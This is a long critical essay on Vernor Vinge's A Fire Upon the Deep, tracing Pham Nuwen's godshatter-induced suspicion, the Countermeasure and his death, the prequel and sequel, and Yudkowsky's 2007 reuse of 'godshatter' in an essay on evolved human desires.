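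The Rider Myth, which Greenstalk told earlier, now looks sinister. In the myth, someone built the first skrodes and raised the first Riders to sentience four or five billion years ago, and then a catastrophe destroyed that creator and all its works. The Riders have kept the old design while they wait for the creator to return. The Blight is also about four or five billion years old, and Pham decides that it helped design both the skrodes and the Riders.

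Pham moves onto the command deck and locks the hatch so that only he can open it. He tries to cut every other privileged link to the ship's automation, and he takes away Blueshell's workshop equipment in a confrontation that nearly turns violent. He still needs Blueshell, who knows the ship far better than he does, so he has Blueshell explain every step but won't let him demonstrate anything. This takes extra time while the pursuing fleets gain on them. Blueshell warns Ravna that Pham's security programs are turning the ship into a system of booby traps, and that at the Bottom of the Beyond any sudden stress could cause something bizarre, such as a loss of air or runaway heat. He says Pham is able only to destroy. Greenstalk tells Ravna that Blueshell is also afraid Pham could be right about him.

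Pham has weighed the evidence, and much of it favours the Riders. He suspects a setup because they came to Relay from Straumli Realm and got Vrinimi to look for the refugee ship. But if they had been the Blight's agents, the Blight would have known about the Tines' world all along, and it found out only at Harmonious Repose. Blueshell was loyal even there, since he knew about the remote devices in Pham's armour and didn't warn the enemy. Ravna argues that only the skrodes are dangerous, that Greenstalk's is gone, and that very little risk remains.

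Pham replies that no risk is small when the stakes are this high. But by his own account, the stakes are just as high if he refuses Blueshell's help. If he trusts Blueshell too much, the Rider or some part of him may betray them, and if he doesn't use Blueshell, the Blight's fleet will shoot them out of space. Since either mistake would lose everything, he has to compare how likely each one is, and he has just conceded most of Ravna's case about that.

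When Ravna suggests that the godshatter can't know Blueshell, Pham insists that it isn't making him act this way and that he is doing what any person should do. His history gives this some support, since he grew up at a court where his relatives planned to murder him, and he was checking Vrinimi's claims before Old One died. Also in chapter 25, before the trouble with Greenstalk, he decides that Steel, the Tine ruler who holds Jefri, has hidden technology and plans to use it for blackmail. He is wrong about the technology, since Jefri's friend Amdi, a pack of puppies, solved the mathematics that made Pham suspicious. But Steel is preparing a trap for the ship.

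Three weeks after Blueshell's warning, Pham installs automation he has spent several days rewriting for use at the Bottom. All four travellers are on the command deck, and after half an hour they hear banging down the corridor. The ship is losing tonnes of water into space. The beam weapons Pham set up to guard the workshop are firing continuously and have melted the checkpoint, and the workshop is on fire. The diagnostics show nothing wrong because they are repeating old reports. Pham can't let the air out to smother the fire because his weapons have fused everything shut, and the vents keep supplying it with air. He tries Blueshell's suggestion for closing them through the software, but before the vents close, the fire reaches the half-finished armour, which explodes.

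They lose most of the workshop, half their water, and any chance of wearing armour on the Tines' world. The landing boat loses its higher automation, and the rocket drive can now manage only 0.4 gees. The ship left Relay without its final consistency checks, and much of what went wrong had nothing to do with Pham's changes, but his security programs made the failures worse.

Ravna expects Pham to blame the Riders. Instead he consults Blueshell more, though he still won't let him change the automation. When Ravna asks about it, Pham denies any change of heart and says he tried to balance the risks and got it wrong. But the narration attributes the change to the godshatter, which had relied too much on Pham doing everything himself and was now "turning down the paranoia a little".

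That line is told from Ravna's point of view, so it could be her opinion rather than a fact, but Vinge's notes suggest that she is right. On 3 May 1991 he wrote that he should probably make it clearer that Pham's paranoia is unnatural, and he connected this with reducing the valid grounds for suspecting the Riders. In a fragment dated 10 June, Pham claims that the Riders were probably agents before he met them and that they helped bring down Relay. Ravna answers that he had explained the fall of Relay differently before. The printed scene omits this accusation and has Pham argue that the Riders were innocent at Relay, so the evidence does less to explain his continued distrust.

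The fire is weaker evidence that the programs chose badly, because Vinge needed it for other reasons. He was delighted that it removed exactly the abilities of Pham and the ship that were causing inconsistencies elsewhere in the story, and he called the scene "a reverse deus ex machina". He also worried that readers in 1992 wouldn't believe so many apparently unconnected failures, and guessed that after 1996 or so such failures might be a cliché of the daily news.

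If the godshatter can raise and lower Pham's suspicion while he is awake, his account of it is wrong. The fugues are then only the part of its influence he can detect, because he notices the missing hours. The distrust leaves no gap in his memory, and he experiences it as his own good sense and has reasons for it. His denial is therefore weak evidence, even if it is sincere.

### The fleet battle

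Three fleets are chasing the *Out of Band II* by this time. One belongs to the Blight and another to the Alliance for the Defense, a league that regards humans as the Blight's instrument and has destroyed Sjandra Kei, killing billions. The third is what remains of Sjandra Kei's Commercial Security company, mostly converted freighters, whose crews want revenge on the Alliance. Ravna once suggested asking these crews to attack the Blight's ships instead. Pham gave her a blank look and said "Not yet, maybe not ever." She was partly relieved, because she didn't want the last of her people to die for her.

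Less than a week from the Tines' world, Pham goes into his longest fugue. For three days he stares at the display, and Ravna can't get him to eat. He comes out of it thinner but more normal than he has seemed in weeks, calls the Riders to the bridge, and proposes what Ravna had suggested. She now thinks of her idea as a nightmare, but it has somehow come to fit the godshatter's plans. They have little time, because in about twelve hours Sjandra Kei's ships will have matched course with the Alliance and will exhaust themselves attacking it.

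The crew needs to reach one fleet without the others listening. By luck, the Riders still have a third of a cipher that Commercial Security made for its own communications. Their third never reached its destination, and the company assumed that the whole cipher was compromised. The crew aims a narrow beam at one straggler, the *Ølvira*. Its captain, Kjet Svensndot, passes the call to his commanders, Owner Limmende and her chief of staff, and Pham pleads with them to fight the Blight.

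Limmende refuses to follow Pham's guidance in battle unless he first turns back and lets her people board, which would mean giving up a sixty-hour lead. She has good reason. If his story is true, something valuable and dangerous lies ahead, and he and the Blight are the two parties best able to use it. If Sjandra Kei's fleet destroys itself fighting the Blight, he will have the prize alone, and she fears what he might turn out to be. He can't settle her doubts, because he doesn't know what Old One put into him. Vinge did know whose work it was, and wrote in a note that he wanted the speaker at Relay "to really be Old One".

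The link to the flagship then fails, and Svensndot discovers that his commanders never sent current pictures of themselves. His own ship had animated their faces from old advertising material. Blueshell interrupts Pham, pushes in front of the camera and demands to know whether there are Skroderiders aboard the flagship. There are some, hired in an emergency after the battle at Sjandra Kei. Blueshell wilts and rolls out of sight. The Blight has probably taken over the flagship through the Riders aboard. If so, Pham was right to fear Riders in general. But he has no more reason than before to suspect Blueshell, since Blueshell himself asked about the Riders.

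Ravna still has to persuade Svensndot. She tells him and his two Dirokime officers about Old One and what has become of Pham, and the officers, who grew up with the story of Fentrollar, go still. She can't say what Pham will do when he arrives, and explains that he doesn't know either, because the insight comes a little at a time. Svensndot thinks that anything able to destroy the Blight would have to be unwholesomely strange, and Ravna's misery makes the story more credible to him. He offers to sound out friends in the fleet and perhaps to help in spite of his headquarters.

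Then the Zone boundary surges over them all, and they spend more than a hundred hours in the Slow Zone, where the ultradrive doesn't work. Pham passes the time studying recordings of every ship in the three fleets. Once they get out, he tells the others, "I'll know what to do. Not why I must do it, but what." This is the novel's plainest description of what he gets from the godshatter.

The ships return to the Beyond, and Svensndot fights the Blight's fleet on Pham's advice. Ships on ultradrive are hard to hit because they jump several times a second and can pass through almost the same space as an enemy without meeting it. An attacker has to match the other ship's jumps exactly and then flood the area with weapon drones. About two hundred of Sjandra Kei's ships survive, but enough of the Blight's ships also survive to destroy the Tines' world, and they keep coming.

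The attack has failed by any ordinary measure, and Pham, who had been so sure of the godshatter, can't explain it. A reader who signs the notes "jdv" complained to Vinge that it was discouraging not to know why the battle was a success, and asked him to emphasize at the end that the right ships had been destroyed. Vinge thought he had done a little to address the complaint, but he withheld the reason, so a first-time reader is about as puzzled as Pham.

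Pham now distrusts the Riders more than ever. The ship reaches the Tines' world moving at seventy kilometres a second relative to the planet, although he and Blueshell had supposedly corrected for this three weeks earlier. Blueshell thinks a software bug has reversed a sign. Pham orders him off the deck and flies the correction by hand. The fire has limited the drive to 0.4 gees, so the burn takes about five hours, and the Blight's fleet is less than fifty-three hours away. In a note on the scene, Vinge calculated that the same burn would take half an hour at four gees.

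Pham learns what the battle was for only at the end of the book, while he is using Countermeasure, which will drop the whole region into the Slow Zone. The Blight's surviving ships are then thirty light-years away, a little over a day's flight by ultradrive at the Bottom. In the Slow Zone, the best way to travel between stars is by ramscoop, a drive that collects its fuel from gas in space. Ships built to work near the boundary, including the *Out of Band II*, carry ramscoops so that they can get home if they are caught in the Slowness. Some of the Blight's ships had them too, and these were the ones Pham needed destroyed. "We killed all the speed-capable ones," he tells Ravna, and the rest will take a thousand years to get there.

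The Blight's ships would need a thousand years to travel the thirty light-years to the Tines' world. Vinge calculated in a note of 19 June 1991 that this is three percent of the speed of light, or about 9,000 kilometres a second. A ramscoop travelling at about thirty percent of light speed would make the trip in about a hundred years, so the battle gave the Tines' world roughly nine hundred extra years. The Tine engineer Scrupilo has read in a human database that, without outside help, his people are centuries away from building a starship. If the Blight's ships had arrived in a hundred years, the Tines might still have been learning from their first visitors, but a thousand years could be enough for them to have ships of their own.

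This explains why a delay was worth so many lives, but not why ships cut off from the Blight would still be dangerous. In July 1991 Vinge inferred a possible reason from the godshatter's actions. If killing the ramscoop ships mattered that much, he wrote, there was probably still something on the Tines' world that could help the Blight, even after the region fell into the Slow Zone. He tagged the note as an idea for a sequel.

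## Pham's death, and what he learns about himself

By chapter 41 of *A Fire Upon the Deep*, the fighting on the Tines' world is over. Steel's troops have gone, and Blueshell has died rescuing Jefri. Ravna and Greenstalk have landed the *Out of Band II*, crumpling the drive spines on its underside. The Blight's fleet is forty-five hours away. Pham is aboard the refugee ship, under a stone dome in Steel's castle, with only Pilgrim, one of the Tines.

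### How the Countermeasure works

The device everyone has been chasing is the mould on the refugee ship's walls. Months earlier, Jefri and Amdi had found wispy grey clumps of it behind some quilting, and Jefri was glad Steel had covered it up. It has since grown out into the hold as a mass of light that keeps changing shape and colour. Pham sits cross-legged inside it, shivering and mumbling. Half his hair has burned away, and part of the mass is deep in his chest, though Ravna sees no blood.

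Ravna has read about machines like the Countermeasure, which come from the Transcend but work at the Bottom of the Beyond. They aren't sentient, so they stay within the limits of the lower Zones, but they make the best possible use of what those Zones allow. Pham tells her that the device caused all the recent turbulence in the Zones by acting without coordination, and that he is now guiding it. In a note on the chapter, Vinge describes this guidance as part of Pham's function and cites the smaller surge during the voyage as an example of what happens without it.

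Sandor Arbitration Intelligence, a military corporation of the High Beyond, had guessed much of the device's history in an earlier posting on the Known Net. It supposed that someone had defeated a previous Blight and then distributed an enormous number of copies of the defence, in case any copy of the Blight's recipe survived. The Straumli researchers woke both the Blight and a copy of the defence. The new copy was weak, so it retreated to depths that no Power would think of entering, and it would need outside help to return.

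Because Powers can't function at the Bottom, the Blight was unlikely to look for the device hidden there, but there was also nothing there that could direct the device. Godshatter solves this by putting a Power's plans into a mind that can survive at the Bottom. In March 1991 Vinge considered having Pham say that something was waiting for godshatter, and reminded himself to make clear that it wasn't waiting for Old One's in particular.

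With Pham directing it, the Countermeasure draws energy from the sun and pushes the Zone boundary back toward the galactic core. Conditions on the Tines' world become like those of the High Beyond, or perhaps the lowest part of the Transcend. Outside, the engineer Scrupilo realizes he has been staring at the sun for five seconds without hurting his eyes. The air turns cold, the sky goes black, and soon the stars are the brightest light on the hillside.

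Ravna is horrified, because starships also go faster in a higher Zone. The Blight's fleet had been almost two days away. Its speed jumps to twenty light-years an hour, which leaves barely two hours, and then to thirty. Before long the fleet is five minutes away, with thirty light-years still to go. But the Countermeasure can also do more in a higher Zone, and it now gets the attention of something very far away. Pham doesn't know what that is. He thinks something beyond the Powers designed the device, which may be a signal to its designers or may work like an insect bite, provoking a much larger reaction. The reaction comes, and the boundary rushes back outward past the planet and the fleet. The Blight's ships are now in the Slow Zone, a thousand years' travel away.

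In one note, Vinge wants to make it very explicit that Pham is using the Countermeasure to call for help. He then sees that this fits poorly with the smaller surge, which the device caused with nobody guiding it, and concludes that the device can apparently affect some things by itself.

### The price of the surge

Pham thinks the surge will rise a thousand light-years, or perhaps ten thousand. The Countermeasure holds traces of Jefri and Johanna's parents, Arne and Sjana, the researchers who conspired to smuggle it out. They thought the surge might reach into the Transcend and seal off the Blight there. Pham infers that this is how the previous Blight died.

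The surge also covers everyone in between. Ravna thinks of the aliens who supported the massacre at Sjandra Kei, and then of the trillions who lived in peace. Under the novel's rules, their ships can no longer outrun light, a message to the next star takes years, and the automation that ran their societies stops working. Ravna expects the Countermeasure to kill a million civilizations. The change is permanent, and the narration places the region as deep in the Slow Zone as Old Earth.

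Kara.Reviews' *Review of A Fire Upon the Deep* doubts that killing billions and stranding whole planets can be moral, but considers it probably necessary. The best evidence for necessity is Sandor's posting. Most hostile Powers lose interest or fall apart within about ten years, so their victims' neighbours can wait them out. Sandor saw no sign that the Blight was changing internally, and feared that it would become the only sentient thing in the High Beyond and remain so indefinitely. If Sandor was right, the Blight's rule would be as permanent as the stranding, but people stranded in the Slow Zone can still live and rebuild, while the Blight's victims can't. However, Sandor had been watching for only a year, which isn't long enough to show that the Blight would last indefinitely.

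Critics differ on how much these deaths darken the ending. The SF Encyclopedia calls the novel "bracingly chill in its ultimate implications". The novelist Jo Walton reads it as an epic contest of good against evil that ends in a "transcendent victory", with something of the joy of fantasy. The text supports Walton's reading for the main characters. Vinge gives the million civilizations only a few sentences, in Ravna's thoughts and in the account of Pham's last moments, and shows none of the people who die.

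Kara.Reviews also complains that the resolution comes quickly and is almost a deus ex machina. Vinge feared this himself. In a note to his reader jrf, he imagines someone suspecting that an author who has already pulled one Power beyond the Powers out of a hat might bring "poor Pham" back too. He also thought a straightforward explanation would make the ending seem less ad hoc. Vinge does prepare for much of the ending. The Riders' myth, the Zone storms and Sandor's posting all come well before chapter 41, and together they suggest an ancient enemy of the Blight that can disturb the Zones. But the reader can't learn from them who or what answers Pham's call, so the complaint is fair about that part.

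### What Old One had hidden

Vinge had trouble with the death scene because he wanted the reader, at least, to have "absolute knowledge" that Pham's memories of Canberra and the Qeng Ho were real, and he hadn't found a plausible way to provide it. His reader jrf asked why Pham couldn't just say so, and thought it would be fine to tell everything from Ravna's point of view. Vinge considered switching to Pham's point of view, or even to the godshatter's, which would let him explain more clearly what was happening, but he wrote that this had the usual drawback of being inside a "godly" character.

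In the published scene, Vinge switches to Pham's point of view and admits that the experience is beyond description, so he offers a comparison. Pham stands with Old One on an empty beach where the grains of sand are planets and stars. The sea has drawn back, letting thought reach places that had been dark, and the water is now returning as a wall higher than any mountain. *CountermeasureAndGodshatter* (2004), a short web page about this passage, calls it an attempt to "tiptoe along the edge of reality".

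Until the last few seconds of his life, Pham thinks he is a tool that someone made and used and can now throw away, "a man who never was". What is left of Old One stays with him as the higher Zone ebbs, and for once it doesn't push him aside. It brushes against his mind the way a person might pet a loyal dog, then tells him that he is more like a brave wolf. It confirms that it built his body from several corpses in the junkyard at Relay. But it could revive only one mind and one set of memories, and they belonged to a real man. It says he was so strong that it "could never control [him] without first casting [him] into doubt".

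Then the barriers in his memory give way. He knows that his life on Canberra was real, along with Cindi, the girl he loved there as a boy, his centuries with the Qeng Ho, and the last flight of the *Wild Goose*. At Relay, when he told Ravna about that flight, he could translate the ship's name only as something like "wild witless bird". He looks up at her and tries to tell her that he is real, but the Slow Zone closes over him before he can speak. Vinge planned this as "a last, poignant failure of communication". Ravna had angrily told Pham that his memories were false, and she doesn't learn from him that this was wrong.

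Old One is an unreliable witness because it forged the records at Relay and hid the truth from Pham for months. Since it could take away his certainty, it could presumably also give him a false one as he dies. How far the memories count as evidence depends on why the barriers gave way. The narrator says that Old One's control may have failed or that the memories may be its final gift, and adds that it no longer matters which. If the control failed, the memories surfaced on their own and Old One can't have invented them to comfort him, whereas Pham has only Old One's word for them if they were a gift.

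Vinge's notes make clear what he meant. In his plan for the scene, the godshatter releases "the truth" as a last kindness, having withheld it as part of its means of control. He was less sure how the withholding worked, and followed his explanation with "mumble mumble hand-waving". The revelation is easy to miss. EBSCO's reference essay on the novel describes Pham simply as a creation of Old One. Pham believes this too until the page on which he dies, but it is true only of his body.

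Vinge also had to decide how final to make Pham's death. In a draft, Johanna gets a coldsleep box running in just under three hours, and they put his remains in it, though its diagnostics report that not even a Power could recover what no longer exists. Vinge thought many readers were tired of superscience stories in which death doesn't matter because revival is always possible, so he cut the coldsleep box. In the published book, the Countermeasure goes dark and looks like rotted wood, and Pham's flesh has merged with it.

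### Doubt as a means of control

Old One's explanation that its control depended on Pham's doubt can't apply to everything it did to him. At Relay it took over his body and spoke through his mouth while he was still boasting about his career, before anyone had told him it might be false. That required bandwidth and the receivers in his back. His only uncertainty then was about the gaps in his memory, which he put down to freezing. So the control that depended on doubt must be the kind that works on a man who is awake and making his own decisions.

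The best illustration is in chapter 33, where Pham tells Ravna during an argument that all he has is the godshatter and a bunch of memories that "may be the biggest fakes of all". He adds that he will use what he has, whatever he is, to get Old One's godshatter to the Tines' world. If he trusted his memories, he could weigh decades of command against an impulse he can't explain. Since he doesn't, the godshatter is the only thing he has whose origin he is sure of, so he relies on Old One's plan.

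Other people were largely responsible for Pham's doubt. Ravna had told him Grondr's guess as if it were fact, and Old One only had to hide the proof that they were wrong. Old One probably didn't plan this with the voyage in mind, because until the attack on Relay it thought the Blight was harmless and refused to help. It may first have wanted a more manageable agent at Relay, and the doubt then made Pham easier for the godshatter to steer. The novel leaves that part of the scheme unexplained.

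### Which of his choices were his own

Old One possessed Pham, used his mind during the fugues, distorted his judgment and let him believe that his past was false. These kinds of interference affect Pham's responsibility in different ways, and he can keep control of himself in one respect while losing it in another.

Pham doesn't choose what he does while Old One possesses him. Old One gives the warning on the beach at Relay and decides to call down the ship. It does admit to relying on Pham's instincts, and the charm and quick reflexes that Ravna admires at the Wandering Company could well have been Pham's. But Old One's use of his reflexes doesn't make the decisions his. The death scene also suggests how possession felt, since the narrator remarks that Old One left Pham's awareness alone "for once".

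In a fugue, Pham loses a few hours or days and comes back with a conviction. He still has to decide whether to act on it. The best argument that this decision is his own is that he makes it openly. He tells the others that he knows what to do but not why, so they can refuse, and the first commander he asks does. People often act on advice they can't evaluate, and a patient who takes a doctor's advice without understanding the medicine is still making a choice. But a patient can ask a second doctor, and Pham has nobody else to ask. He also can't tell whether Old One gave him his willingness to trust the conviction. On balance, the decision to rely on the godshatter seems to be his own, though the plans come from the godshatter.

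His judgment of the Riders is a harder case, because he has reasons for it and can state them. This is when he tells Ravna, "I still have charge of my soul." The strongest evidence for that claim comes a little later in the conversation, when he says he is glad he needs Blueshell because it means he doesn't have to kill him, and Ravna thinks Pham is about to cry. A man wholly taken over by suspicion would have no reason to be glad of an excuse. Some part of Pham evidently disliked the conclusion he was reaching and looked for a reason not to act on it.

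The case against him is that the godshatter seems to set how much weight he gives to the danger, so he could reason perfectly and still reach a conclusion that wasn't really his. He would then be less to blame for bullying Blueshell, but would also deserve less credit for relenting after the fire, when the godshatter eased off. But his relief at not having to kill conflicts with his suspicion, which therefore probably didn't cause it.

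Pham's false belief about his past bears mainly on his consent to the sale at Relay. That consent would have counted for little if Old One had invented his wish to reach the Transcend along with his memories. The disclosure removes that objection. Pham had once joined a fleet heading for the galactic core in search of elder races, so he would naturally want to see the Transcend, and he asked for the journey himself.

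But he didn't know what he was agreeing to. He thought he was bargaining for a trip, but Old One already had receivers in his back and was using him to question the Riders. He really did want to visit the Transcend, but nobody asked him to consent to the receivers, the questioning or, later, the godshatter.

His last act raises nearly all of these problems. The best case for calling it his own is that he announced the aim while awake, travelled for months to carry it out, and doesn't resist when the Countermeasure enters his chest. Ravna thinks he looks more at peace than ever before. He also has his own reasons to want the Blight destroyed, including grief for Old One. Old One had the aim first and called it vengeance, but people can sincerely adopt someone else's aim.

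Pham finds out what the Countermeasure is while he is operating it, and says that even Old One had only guessed. By the time he knows that the surge will cover thousands of light-years, it is already coming. He is responsible for setting off something enormous without knowing what it was, which is serious, but neither he nor anyone else on the ship weighed a million civilizations against the Blight and decided that they should die.

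Old One's final compliment also suggests that Pham was not always a willing partner. If he would have agreed to everything, Old One wouldn't have needed to weaken him. It must have expected him to refuse something, and Vinge's next novel about him makes it easy to see why.

### Pham's earlier life

*A Deepness in the Sky* (1999) is set some 30,000 years before *A Fire Upon the Deep*, according to the SF Encyclopedia. Its characters live in the Slow Zone and don't know that other Zones exist. An expedition of Qeng Ho traders and a fleet from a society called the Emergents travel to a star that stays dark for about two centuries and then shines for a few decades. The Emergents attack the Qeng Ho and rule the survivors, who include Pham. He uses a false name and pretends to be a foolish old braggart while he plans a revolt.

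The Emergents' power comes from Focus, a virus that lets them fix a person's mind on one speciality. In *So High, So Low, So Many Things to Know* (2011), Walton explains that the Focused care about nothing else, work without stopping and are unquestionably slaves. Their owners use them for translation, piloting and running automation. Walton also explains that Focus tempts Pham because it would give him the advantage he has always lacked in pursuing his dream of an interstellar empire. In pursuing that dream he developed the Qeng Ho, whose broadcasts of information and technical standards help fallen civilizations recover and become better customers.

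Pham plans to overthrow the Emergents and use their Focused slaves for his own purposes. Ezr Vinh, a young trader whose girlfriend Trixia has been Focused, works out what he intends and won't accept it. Pham gives up his plan to use the slaves, and with it the empire he hoped to build. After the revolt, he sets out to free the slaves on the Emergents' own worlds.

Pham's fugues on the *Out of Band II* resemble Focus. A Focused person is a human mind that someone else uses as a component, and a fugue turns Pham's mind into a processor for Old One's programs. Pham, who finally refused to own Focused people, becomes something like one himself. Vinge can't have intended the parallel in 1992, since he hadn't yet written the prequel, but anyone who reads the prequel first will see it. Amy Harlib, reviewing both books for Strange Horizons, names slavery and mind control among the themes of *A Deepness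 in the Sky*, yet describes the Pham of *A Fire Upon the Deep* as an "enhanced" human with augmented mental powers, which makes the godshatter sound like a benefit.

According to Booklist's review, the prequel, *A Deepness in the Sky*, goes far toward explaining how Pham became so shrewd and such a reluctant hero. In it, he spends decades hiding his identity from people who specialize in controlling minds, and he defeats them. If Pham had a clear memory of this, Old One would find it hard to control him from inside his head.

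The prequel, *A Deepness in the Sky*, ends happily, with Pham hoping to find the secret at the heart of the galaxy. Readers of *A Fire Upon the Deep* know that the heart of the galaxy is the Unthinking Depths, and that everything he wants is in the other direction. In *A Deepness in the Sky, the Tragical History of Pham Nuwen*, Walton (2008) considers this fact, which no character in the prequel knows, the most important thing about the story. She compares the effect to watching a film hero board a train to the segregated South when he could have caught one to Montreal, and she admires Vinge for achieving it without mentioning it in the book.

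One commenter on Walton's essay objects that Pham only states this plan and has more than two hundred years of other business to attend to first. That is true within the prequel, but *A Fire Upon the Deep* shows that he did go. *A Finite Future* (2011) adds that he is heading the wrong way but "will end up in the Beyond anyway". However, he is dead when he arrives there, and in the possession of a Power.

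Some readers refused to accept that the Pham of *A Fire Upon the Deep* and the Pham of its prequel were the same man. Peterson (1999), in *Deepness in the Sky comments*, started an argument about this on Usenet, an early system of online discussion groups. The Pham of the prequel is several hundred years old and a legend on the scale of Napoleon, and he proposes the voyage to the core himself. The Pham of the first book says at Relay that he is sixty-seven, that he has made and lost fortunes, and that he was lucky to get aboard as a programmer under a captain crazier than he was. Peterson preferred the Pham of the first book and thought Vinge should have kept him.

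Lydia Nickerson replied that Pham sees himself as essentially a failure, while others see his career as a triumph, and that at Relay he is also trying to impress people and hide his weak spots. She attributed the wrong age to a lie or to damage. Her answer explains his opinion of his career well, but not who commanded the fleet. Damaged memory explains that better, because he can't get the captain's name and sex right.

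Another participant, posting as Coyu, suggested that the captain was a distorted memory of Sammy Park, a Qeng Ho officer in the prequel. Peterson thought Park was far too hard-headed for such a scheme. The captain could also be a memory of Anne Reynolt, a former resistance leader whom the Emergents had Focused. She joins Pham at the end of the prequel, which might explain why he first calls the captain "her", but neither book confirms this. Old One's assurance that it was all real covers the main events of Pham's life, but not necessarily every number or rank.

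Another theory, also from a comment on Walton's essay, is that Pham never reached the Depths and that Old One reconstructed him from stories about his life. This revives Grondr's guess, and another commenter repeats the old objection that nobody in the Beyond has heard of the Qeng Ho. The theory also contradicts what Old One tells Pham when it has nothing left to gain from him.

### The survivors' dispute

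*The Children of the Sky* (2011) returns to the Tines' world, where Ravna has revived the other children from the refugee ship and is raising them. They come from Straumli Realm, near the top of the Beyond. In Publishers Weekly's *After Singularity, Chop Wood, Carry Water* (2011), Vinge points out that their civilization was more advanced than Ravna's, and that they are now stuck with her in a much more primitive place. He thinks some conflict between generations is inevitable, even desirable, and that these children face an unusual problem in proving themselves.

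Ravna regards Pham as the man who saved the children. As they grow up, some of them form what they call the Disaster Study Group and question her whole account. They doubt that their parents, the best researchers in Straumli Realm, could have been foolish enough to release a monster. They ask whether the Blight was really evil, and whether the true disaster was what Pham did with the Countermeasure.

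Readers of the first novel have seen the Blight murder and enslave people, so they have good reason to side with Ravna. The children slept through all of that, but they can see the damage the surge did. Medicine and automation they took for granted no longer work, nobody is coming to rescue them, and they may never leave the planet. They can't reach the Known Net, where they could have learned about the Blight's victims. To prove what Pham did for them, Ravna has only her own testimony and the records of a ship she controls, and those who already distrust her have little reason to accept either.

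## The 2007 essay that gave the word a second meaning

Eliezer Yudkowsky gave godshatter its second meaning in November 2007, before Vinge had published *The Children of the Sky*. Yudkowsky had been borrowing from Vinge for more than ten years by then, and he knew *A Fire Upon the Deep* well enough to have made up his own explanation of the Zones.

### What Yudkowsky took from Vinge

Growing up in the 1980s and 1990s, Yudkowsky hoped to upload his mind into a computer, walk through his favourite fictional worlds and build a planet of his own. Then he borrowed Vinge's *True Names* from a library. On page 47, Vinge wrote that history would reach a kind of singularity and the world would pass beyond our understanding. Yudkowsky recalled in *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams* (1998) that he first thought Vinge was right, and then that he now knew how he would spend the rest of his life.

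A few months later he published "Staring Into The Singularity", about minds smarter than ours and how incomprehensible they would be. He announced it on a mailing list together with a second page, "Algernon's Law" (Yudkowsky 1996, *Sites*). The law is that any simple enhancement of the human mind is a net evolutionary disadvantage. The announcement doesn't explain why, but presumably selection would already have made any simple change that helped people leave more descendants. So Yudkowsky was writing about both Vinge's subject and the evolution of the mind from the start, though on separate pages.

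Yudkowsky also adopted Vinge's vocabulary, writing about Powers as beings he expected to exist. At first he was sure they would be ethical, and he thought this meant he would survive and become one himself. By 1998 he still expected them to be ethical but was no longer sure that this would stop them from taking people apart for spare atoms. That September, in *Singularity debate*, Yudkowsky (1998) parodied the King James Bible in a passage where the Singularity makes itself known to "Vinge, a mathematician".

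Yudkowsky's longest early discussion of the novel is in *Singularity Analysis* (1998), in a list of sixteen reasons why superintelligences might leave human beings alone, or at least leave the world recognizable. He calls all sixteen "Zone Barriers", after Vinge's Zones. He admires the audacity of Vinge's version but rates it "not plausible", and can't see how it would happen outside science fiction. For fun, he supplies the mechanism that Vinge left out. In this version, Cloud People at the centre of the galaxy use up a substance needed for thought, so nobody else there can think. The Blight was stealing this substance, which is how it killed Old One. Countermeasure either got the Cloud People to smother the Blight or drained the substance from that part of the galaxy.

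Another entry, on conflicts between Powers, opens with a question he credits to Pham Nuwen, about whether the big boys have wars. Pham does say the words, on the beach at Relay, but Old One is speaking through him at the time.

In the same text, Yudkowsky holds a view of human desires almost opposite to the one he would defend in 2007. He thinks that as a mind becomes more intelligent, its arbitrary goals, those with no deeper justification, will tend to give way to rational ones. He gives an 85 percent chance that there is a point past which the rational goals are certain to win, at least for AIs that humans could design. He counts the goals that evolution gave people as arbitrary and says he wouldn't hesitate to lose his own. He makes fun of "futurian chocolateers", who expect their superintelligent future selves to still enjoy chocolate.

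*Singularity Analysis* mentions the Powers, the Zones, Old One, the Blight and Countermeasure, but not godshatter, and the word doesn't appear in the 1996 and 1998 mailing-list posts either. He may have used it elsewhere before 2007. In these early texts he is mainly interested in what the Powers are like and might want, and much less in what one of them could leave in a human mind.

### Inclusive genetic fitness

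Yudkowsky (2007) was discussing inclusive genetic fitness when he finally used the word in *Thou Art Godshatter*. Inclusive genetic fitness measures how well an organism's gene variants spread through its own offspring and through relatives who share them. He warns that it isn't a count of shared genes, since by his figure a chimpanzee shares 95 percent of your genes, yet your sister counts as only half related to you.

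The two numbers measure different things. Selection acts only on genes that vary within a population, because a version that everyone already carries can't become more common. Suppose your mother has one copy of a rare variant and passed it to you. She had a 50 percent chance of passing it to your sister too, while a random stranger almost certainly doesn't have it.

In 1964 the biologist W. D. Hamilton turned this into a rule. Suppose a variant makes you help your sister, and as a result you have *c* fewer children and she has *b* more. The variant spreads when half of *b* is greater than *c*. If you have one fewer child, she must have more than two extra children for the variant to spread.

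An organism can follow this rule quite well without wanting to. John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, two founders of evolutionary psychology, describe organisms as adaptation-executers rather than fitness-maximizers. An adaptation-executer acts on drives that helped its ancestors reproduce, without aiming at reproduction, whereas a fitness-maximizer would do whatever it expected to spread its genes. It's hard to tell the two apart while the old drives still lead to children, and much easier once they don't. In *Thou Art Godshatter*, Yudkowsky explains why people are adaptation-executers, though he doesn't use the term.

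### A creature that wants only descendants

Yudkowsky wrote the essay for Overcoming Bias, a blog to which he and the economist Robin Hanson contributed. GreaterWrong (2007), which now carries it, dates it to 13 November 2007, eleven days after his essay "An Alien God", also on evolution. He calls evolution "the blind idiot god" or, more cheerfully, the Evolution Fairy, and describes it as obsessed with the number of copies a gene produces.

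He asks why selection, if it favours only reproductive success, produced people who aren't obsessed with it and whose brains would invent condoms. No one had an explicit concept of inclusive fitness before the twentieth century. People have no instinctive revulsion toward condoms or oral sex, and the brain doesn't check whether sex could produce a child before providing pleasure.

He imagines creatures that care only about passing on their genes. They would have sex only to reproduce, and never with birth control. They would eat because they had worked out that they needed food to have children, and would stop eating candy once it did more harm than good. Women past menopause would look after their grandchildren until illness made them a net drain on resources, and then kill themselves.

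A creature like this is a consequentialist, meaning here that it chooses actions by their expected consequences. Yudkowsky has met people who object that it would starve without a separate drive to eat. He answers that it would eat because it knew it would otherwise starve and leave no children. Curiosity looks like a harder case, but Yudkowsky says the creature would have a reason to investigate even without a specific one if it knew that it would otherwise miss everything it had no reason to look for.

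Both answers require the creature to know a great deal. Yudkowsky agrees that an agent that set out to maximize its fitness would fail without detailed knowledge of what leads to reproductive success. Biologists have only recently understood some of the causes. His examples are reciprocal altruism, in which animals do favours for others who return them, and costly signalling, in which they advertise their quality with displays that are hard to fake.

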